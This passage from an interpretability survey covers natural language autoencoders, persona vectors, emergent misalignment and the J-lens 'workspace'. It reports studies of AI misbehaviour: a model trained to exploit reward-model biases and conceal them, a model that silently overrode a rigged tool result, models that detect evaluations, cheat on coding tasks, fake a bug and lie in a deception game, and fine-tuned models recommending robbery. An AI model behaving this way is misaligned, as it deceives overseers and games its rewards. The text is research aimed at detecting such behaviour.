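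Other methods supported the explanations in two further cases. In one, a user asked Opus to work out a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Opus read the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only when Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

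In the other case, an early version of Opus sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian kept coming up in the explanations long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

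These are selected cases, and the broader tests show smaller gains. The researchers gave the explanations to a grader and asked questions with known answers, such as what kind of text the activation came from. Scores on all five sets of questions improved during training, but for Opus the classification score rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of what that test measures was already in the explanations after the warm start. A language model given the original text instead would probably have scored highly too.

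In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on activations that no input had produced and that were unlike any the NLAs had been trained on. They took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" and combined the activations for three of the words (king − man + woman). Across four open models, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the fourth word, and almost none contained the word that had been subtracted. Even when explanations of the activation for "woman" alone never contained "queen", explanations of the combination did about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions in the activation rather than guessing a likely topic.

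NLAs have also helped in an exercise where the right answer was known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that doing so would supposedly raise its score. A language model acting as an auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other interpretability tools, in both cases without access to the training data that had implanted the motive.

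### Accurate themes, invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the network was reading. For a passage about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but cite a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into claims and check each one against the passage. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage.

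The researchers also compared the explanations for the last ten words of each passage. A claim that appeared at several of these positions was more likely to be true than one that appeared only once, so they read explanations for recurring themes. But a repeated claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations have much in common and could cause the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

The researchers expected training to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed about the same. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that more than 75% of the claims in the explanations contradicted the source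 text or had no support in it.

An explanation that fails this test so badly can still be informative. Lek and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives a person's "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The names are wrong, but the explanation correctly indicates that the passage reveals someone's full name. Another language model, given only explanations from the released NLAs, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The measure of unsupported claims is also strict, and could count a correct statement about what the network is about to write as unsupported because it isn't in the text so far.

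### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Checking an explanation's claims against the source text does not show whether the explanation is right about the network, and Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't either. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the activation, but that text can be wrong about what the activation does.

They illustrate this with an explanation that makes two claims about a state: that words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" activate it, and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the score will stay the same if the second claim is deleted, or if it is replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new words don't change the reconstruction. Intervening on the state could distinguish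 these versions, because they imply different effects on the network's behavior.

In the deletion experiment, false claims related to the passage mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness and not truth. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the network was doing.

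Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much changing a single claim in an explanation affects the reconstruction. He took explanations from a released NLA for 40 conversations and used the reconstructor to judge how well each one matched its activation. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own explanation matched it better than an explanation of another conversation. He then had a language model change only one claim in each explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few conversations. On average, changing a claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

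The result is less damaging than it looks, because Denamganaï assumes the original explanations are true. His NLA describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for that model were unsupported or false. If the original claim was already wrong, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to do worse with a different wrong claim. Even so, the tiny change in error suggests the score is a poor check on individual claims.

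Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by reversing claims one at a time. In a released NLA for the same model, the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because his test misses some claims that matter. The reconstruction collapsed when he masked the content words but survived paraphrasing, so the score seems to depend on the general sense of the explanation.

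One reply to Šekrst and Geld is that changing "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus's behaviour, so the words must capture something about what the state does. They accept that the edit shows a causal connection between the state and the choice of number. The evidence for this connection comes from the experiment on Opus rather than the reconstruction score. But the same edit might work whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

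Their objection matters most when nobody has an independent record of the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus recognized safety and ability tests as tests without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. This was true for 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations. The figures tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction that represents being tested.

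An internal state of Opus evidently differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that it might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief that the conversation is a test. More realistic prompts would affect all three similarly. To support describing the state as a belief, an experiment would have to separate these possibilities, for example by using a real request that looks like a benchmark question.

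### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the loss, which ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the reconstructor still has to make a single guess. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so it averages 2. Without the word, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The loss therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal".

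Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and random noise has turned it into (0.5, 0.5). The noisy copy is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose between them. Training repeats this with many amounts of noise and rewards texts that help the reconstructor remove it.

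| Model | Unsupported or false claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced false and unsupported claims in all three models with little loss in classification performance, and the text was better written, but most of the claims still had no support in the source. The method still rewards recovering the activation, and gives no more weight than before to whether statements about the network's processing are true. Language models did all the judging, and Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvements to the new reward alone.

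### Training the network to be readable

Dingeto's proposal is to change the network under study, not the NLA. His method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors during the network's training. Each one tries to read a chosen fact from the activations, and the network's weights adjust to make this easier:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

Here w sets how much readability counts. A researcher can later train a new probe for the same facts to check what a verbalizer writes.

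He first tried this on small networks that read stories built from templates, so he knew every fact in the stories. With ordinary training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, in which the verbalizer used false wording that the reconstructor relied on to rebuild the activation. Most of this wording stopped helping when he substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. On networks trained with RECAP, the codes disappeared, and new verbalizers reported the chosen facts correctly almost every time. These networks predicted text hardly any worse than those with ordinary training.

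It is unclear how much of a problem private codes are in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled, paraphrased and translated into French the explanations from their NLAs, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï likewise found that a typical rewrite by an outside model did little harm, although a few did a lot.

Dingeto also applied RECAP to a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. New probes could read the chosen content very accurately, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only about 45% of the time, up from nearly zero. The probes were more useful as a check on the verbalizer. A probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When he edited false explanations to get the best reconstruction score, the probe on the RECAP model still ranked true above false 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary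 model did so only 51% of the time, about chance.

This protection covers only content someone chose in advance, so it loses some of the appeal of a program that writes without being asked. It also requires access to the network's training, and nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of Opus.

### Before relying on an explanation

Suppose an NLA's explanation of one activation reads "A nurse asks about insulin doses; the model is preparing to refuse." A reader can check the claim about the nurse against the conversation, and checking many such claims gives an error rate for the NLA. Šekrst and Geld recommend assuming that claims nobody can check, such as the one about refusing, are wrong at least that often. The claim about refusing deserves little weight if it appears at one word but not at neighbouring words, or in one sample of the verbalizer's text but not in others.

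If it does recur, the researcher can change "refuse" to "answer" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two results are nearly the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, she can add the difference to the network's activation and see whether the network refuses less often than it does after a random change of the same size. Šekrst and Geld suggest this as a routine check. A positive result would show that the state can affect refusals, and an attribution graph could help show whether it normally does.

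How much checking an explanation needs depends on its use. An unchecked explanation may be good enough for deciding what to look at next, as with the Russian replies, where the search of the training data confirmed it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a claim about a network's purpose should pass an intervention test before it goes into a safety audit.

A claim's absence from an explanation is harder to interpret than its presence. In one safety test, Opus sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the explanations for words right next to those statements showed no sign of suspicion. In the auditing exercise, an NLA's explanations of a later layer never mentioned the scoring program, although another NLA's explanations of an earlier layer did. Each NLA reads only one layer, and because it writes hundreds of words per activation, explaining every word of a transcript longer than about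 ten thousand words is impractical. A researcher who finds no mention of a hidden aim may have looked at the wrong layer or the wrong words.

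## Connecting internal features to behaviour

Describing a model's internal state as "preparing to refuse" links that state to behaviour. The link should predict what the model will do on inputs other than those used to find it. Changing the state should also change the behaviour, without side effects that could explain the result.

Side effects are easy to miss. Suppose a researcher suppresses a direction for flattery and the model stops flattering users. But it would also score low on flattery if it had started writing nonsense, so she has to check that its answers still make sense, that it still does well on unrelated tasks, and that suppressing a random direction of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

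Even a clean result from removing a part can mislead about what that part normally does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits that depend on the region. Removing part of a language model can similarly overstate its usual contribution if the removal disrupts other parts, or understate it if other parts compensate.

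### Directions for character traits

A simple way to find a direction for a trait is to subtract averages. The researcher collects answers in which the model shows the trait and answers in which it doesn't, and averages the activations in each group:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose activations have two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then v = (2, 0). To monitor a new activation h, the researcher measures how far it extends along v:

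reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

For h = (2.5, 4) the reading is 2.5, closer to the trait group's 3 than to the other group's 1. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of v to its activations as it runs:

h′ = h + αv

With α = −0.5, the activation (2.5, 4) becomes (1.5, 4), which should weaken the trait. A positive α should strengthen it. But the subtraction includes every average difference between the groups, so if the flattering answers are also longer, v will partly represent length.

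Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated this method in "Persona Vectors" (2025). They studied three traits (evil, sycophancy and making up facts) in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. A language model used each trait's name and a short description to write five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions. The researchers used half the questions to compute the direction and half to test it. Another model graded how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't match the instructions given before taking the averages.

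For monitoring, they took the reading at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This reading's correlation with the answer's trait score was between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of the correlation came from the difference between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and correlations were weaker among prompts of one type. A monitor like this might detect that someone has instructed the model to flatter users, but it would be worse at predicting which of two ordinary questions will get a flattering answer.

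The same vectors tracked changes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Models whose activations had moved further along a trait's vector tended to show more of that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. The vectors for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so each vector is only partly specific to its trait.

Subtracting a vector from a fine-tuned model reduced the unwanted trait but also tended to lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning also worked and did less damage. The added vector already supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise teach, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The researchers remove the vector when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later extension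 to the "Big Five" dimensions of personality, with a vector for each end of each dimension and ways to combine traits by adding vectors.

### Why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. This change in behaviour was harder to name in advance than the traits Chen and colleagues started from.

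Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After the car advice, a user who needed money quickly got suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. "Gives bad car advice" doesn't explain why a model would recommend robbery, so the team at OpenAI looked for a better description in the activations:

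1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. This cut 2.1 million latents to 1,000.
3. They added each of those directions to the original model and kept the ten that made it most malicious, while limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
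4. They interpreted the ten from the texts that activate them most.

Wang and colleagues picked the ten latents that steer most strongly, so these latents were guaranteed to steer. The opposite test gives better evidence, because subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models made the models less malicious.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. In support of this, reasoning models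 that the team had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

The toxic persona latent also predicted malicious behaviour well. The change in its activity separated every malicious model the team examined from every harmless one. In models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

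No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models, so saying that the model has turned into a villain is still too simple. Adding the toxic persona direction produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. Further training can also reduce the general malice without equally reducing the habit that caused it. About 120 examples of secure code cut the insecure-code model's rate of malicious answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But after further training on each, the model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code.

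Wang and colleagues call this a fairly easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. As a harder test, they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning examples. Even then, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But choosing among the 100 by steering still required questions that bring out the misbehaviour.

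Other groups have since found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by adding single features, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

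A feature that appears after fine-tuning might be a result of the misbehaviour instead of a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. It also compares them with random sets of directions of the same size, since any large enough set might affect behaviour just because features overlap in the activations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a rival explanation, in which the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and stable. It proposes training a model on harmful data while rewarding it for answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the model still turned malicious, that would show that a model can shift towards harmful characters without this collapse.

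### A workspace of things the model could say

The features behind emergent misalignment affect a model's general character. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead asked which internal states a model uses when it reasons without writing anything down. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of them.

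The researchers began by looking for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation at position t affects the network's final state at that position and every later one:

J = average of ∂(final state at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t

J is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the network's usual last step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A direction may raise the score of "spider" in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and averaging keeps only the directions that tend to raise it across many prompts.

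This gives one vector per word. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 are active beyond what chance would produce, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that such a small set of vectors can express.

The next experiments tested whether this small component affects the model's behaviour more than its size would suggest. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. In another, it completed sentences like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

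A J-lens vector might work because of how the researchers constructed it, so they also computed directions for the concepts without the lens, by subtracting averages. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What the swap replaces | New item among the top five outputs | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
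| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions. The last row of the table suggests that even the small effect of the remainder mostly passes through the J-space later.

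Other tasks don't seem to need the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also tracks line lengths so that it can break lines in the right place, normally without any count appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear, and swapping it changed the answer but not where the model would break lines.

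Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position had a similarly selective effect. When the researchers did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Translation, summarizing and sonnet writing also got worse, so the J-space is used for more than multi-step reasoning.

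Gurnee and colleagues then used the J-space to change behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, during tasks and trained it to write ethical reflections on what it was doing, but never trained it to behave differently in the tasks. On a test where an agent had faked a software bug and then had to report its progress, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the model as it was before this training did not change its score, so the improvement seems to depend on those vectors. On a second test, which measured deception in role-play, removing the vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

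These results support the claim that some states are unusually available for reports and flexible reasoning. Whether they justify the term "global workspace" depends on how much of global workspace theory the term implies. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, consider the finding a landmark. They also list differences from the brain, where recurrent loops keep information active in the workspace. In a language model, information passes through the layers only once for each word.

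Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way. Dehaene and Naccache found no proof in an early draft that the model did the same, and the researchers added an experiment in which they fed it blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between the two. The effect was visible without the J-lens, so it isn't just a product of that method.

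In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that a model has a set of privileged representations, that these form one unified stream, and that the stream is a workspace in the theory's sense. They think the evidence strongly supports only the first. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on future words, so they might all influence those words without sharing a mechanism. Nobody has yet shown how information enters the J-space, or that the rest of the network consists of separate specialized modules for a workspace to connect.

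Their division seems right. "Workspace" is a fair name for what the vectors do in these experiments, but it suggests more unity than anyone has measured. Even the availability is inconsistent. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The experiments don't measure whether the model has experiences, and the paper takes no position on that question.

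### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a word or part of a word, although the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases. A network may also use concepts that have no name in any language. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and published the work in 2025 as "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero".

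AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for directions in its activations that separate the line of play it prefers from those it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker version of the network had to improve at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on positions that illustrate the concept. Second, the concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

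Four leading grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They attempted puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles, and attempted a new set. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

This connects two levels of description in an unusual way, because the grandmasters had to recognize when the concept applied, much as a chess master recognizes a familiar chunk, but nobody had to put it into words. With four players, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. The filters provide separate evidence that the directions contain something another player can learn. The grandmasters may still have learned something related to AlphaZero's concept instead of the concept itself, since players can choose the same moves for different reasons.

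### From features to beliefs and goals

People usually explain one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025) that researchers should aim to explain AI systems in similar terms. A propositional attitude combines an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, such as "the user is a nurse". Chalmers proposes "thought logging", or recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. An entry might record that the model believes the user is a nurse, or that it has the goal of ending the conversation. He uses terms such as "belief" and "goal" broadly enough that the system need not be conscious or have beliefs exactly like a person's.

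Features fall short of such a log in several ways. A feature usually stands for a concept, and a set of concepts doesn't by itself state a proposition. "Nurse", "user" and "doctor" could all be active whether the user is a nurse asking about a doctor or a doctor asking about a nurse. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the J-lens, which can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model relates them.

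Finding a representation in a model also doesn't show the model's attitude to its content. A model can represent "the user is a nurse" because it believes this, because it is considering the possibility, or because it is writing a story about someone who believes it. A probe trained to detect true statements doesn't distinguish these cases, since beliefs can be false. Baker and colleagues explain why information alone can't identify an error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, yet their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. To call this a misrepresentation, we need to consider how the state guides behaviour.

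What a single internal feature represents can be ambiguous. Some cells in the visual system respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or part of a texture. Correlations are compatible with all three interpretations, and the right one may depend on what the rest of the system does with the signal.

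Chalmers considers several existing methods and finds none sufficient. Probes require someone to choose the propositions beforehand. Sparse autoencoders mainly find concepts. A model's written reasoning contains propositions, but it may not match the process that produced the answer. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared later, produce whole sentences, but many of the claims in them are false. An interpretationist like Dennett would add that beliefs depend partly on the overall pattern of behaviour, in which case no record of internal states could be a complete log of a model's beliefs. A useful log would probably have to combine evidence about the model's internal states with evidence about its behaviour.

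### Working up or working down

Researchers disagree about whether to start with mechanisms or with high-level properties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against starting with mechanisms in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They point out that years of work on neurons and circuits have produced few practical results, and they doubt that any explanation of a huge network could be accurate and still short enough for a person to understand. Meteorologists predict storms without following molecules, and psychologists usually explain behaviour without describing individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with high-level properties such as honesty and look for patterns across many neurons that track them, as Chen and colleagues did with character traits.

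The comparison with weather is a better argument for using high-level descriptions than for ignoring low-level ones. Meteorologists trust pressure and temperature partly because physics explains when these quantities are enough. Researchers don't yet have a similar theory for the directions in a model's activations that represent honesty, so they have to find out by experiment where those directions fail.

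Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved towards practical goals for somewhat different reasons. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, and in December "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" described a broader change. The team would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first, rather than aim mainly at complete reverse engineering. Its members can still study a mechanism in detail if a task requires it, so the change doesn't commit them to working from the top down.

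Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal the same month in "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability". He argues that understanding why a system works leaves people better prepared for changed conditions than finding a fix that happens to work. He also thinks that pursuing full understanding lets researchers measure progress by checking whether a proposed circuit is small and whether the model depends on it. His circuits so far cover only simple tasks in small models.

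Research on emergent misalignment gives both sides some support. Wang and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions. The autoencoder led them to sarcasm, which someone looking for a direction for "evil" might never have tested. But Soligo and colleagues, also in 2025, used a simpler method, subtracting average activations, and found that different misaligned models share nearly the same direction. Both groups controlled the behaviour without a complete circuit, but neither can yet explain step by step how the direction produces a malicious answer.

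Researchers writing in 2026 are less inclined to choose a single starting point. Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit their choice of level as evidence comes in, and accept that each level may explain a different part of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues present the J-lens as a lightweight addition to more detailed methods, and do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, just as the model can continue a passage in Spanish while its J-space contains "French". To find such a habit, researchers would have to examine the rest of the activations, which account for more than 90% of the variance and have far fewer readable labels.

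## Descriptions at different levels that look alike

Researchers label features with words such as "deception" and "can't answer". People use the same words to describe what a model does, and a model can use them to describe itself. This shared vocabulary makes features easier to discuss, but it brings back the other problem Hofstadter raised in 1979, of how to avoid confusing descriptions of one system at different levels when they resemble each other.

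Hofstadter thought that people seldom confuse levels of description that are far apart. They know that the human body consists of trillions of cells, but they don't mistake a description of cells for a description of a person. Confusion is more likely when the levels are described in similar terms. One of his examples was human motives, since people use much the same words for several layers of the mind and easily lose track of which layer they are explaining.

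### A question for the wrong program

PARRY was a chat program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote in the early 1970s to imitate a person with paranoia. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter describes a user who was chatting with PARRY when new text began to appear on top of the old. The operating system, which manages the computer and runs its other programs, caused this, but the user asked PARRY why it was overwriting the screen.

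PARRY had no information about the operating system. Hofstadter compared the question to asking a person why she is making so few red blood cells today. She does make red blood cells, in a sense, but she can't answer by consulting her own thoughts.

Hofstadter blamed the user's mistake on every level of the computer system using the same screen. Output from PARRY and from the operating system looked the same, so the user addressed both as "you". Experienced programmers made similar mistakes, typing a command meant for one program while another was receiving input. Hofstadter considered having the machine work out which level a person meant, but thought this would take more common sense than any program of the time had.

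A modern chat window has the same arrangement. One reply may combine text from a language model, results from a search engine and a refusal from a separate safety filter. Today's models will fluently answer questions about any of these parts, even when they have no information about them.

### Labels taken for functions

Programmers were misleading themselves with names well before anyone labelled a feature. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized what he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to demonstrate, and may fool himself before anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding. He also mocked the name of the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program that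 Herbert Simon had helped to write, and suggested the duller "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Decades later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the same habit among common fallacies about AI, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

Names for features are slightly less arbitrary, since they come from the texts that activate the feature. But a feature that responds to text about lying could be active because the model is lying, because it detects signs that the user is lying, or because its input is a spy novel. When Anthropic published features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, its researchers cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

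A feature can also stay inactive during the behaviour its label names. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players secretly belong to two opposing teams. The model played the hidden leader of one team. The other players asked which team it belonged to, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, although one labelled as secrecy was reliably active. The researchers then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in a Llama model, but it kept lying. Adjusting a feature for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

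These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and they don't show whether the labels were wrong or the model lies through a process that no single feature captures. They do suggest how to test a label like "deception". The feature should be active during lies that weren't used to choose the label and inactive when the model truthfully discusses deception, and suppressing it should make lies less common. Until a label passes these tests, McDermott's advice applies, and "feature 14971" is a safer name than "deception and betrayal".

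### Explanations of a method the model did not use

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some of which compute the last digit while others estimate the total. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, which makes it hard to recognize as a false account of what Haiku did. The training text contains many such explanations written by people, but nothing in it describes the paths that Haiku developed during its own training. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do them. They found the mismatch, which rereading the explanation can't reveal, by examining the attribution graph and changing the features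 involved.

People do something similar. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. They worded these explanations much as they did those for real choices. The researchers could tell that the explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of each choice.

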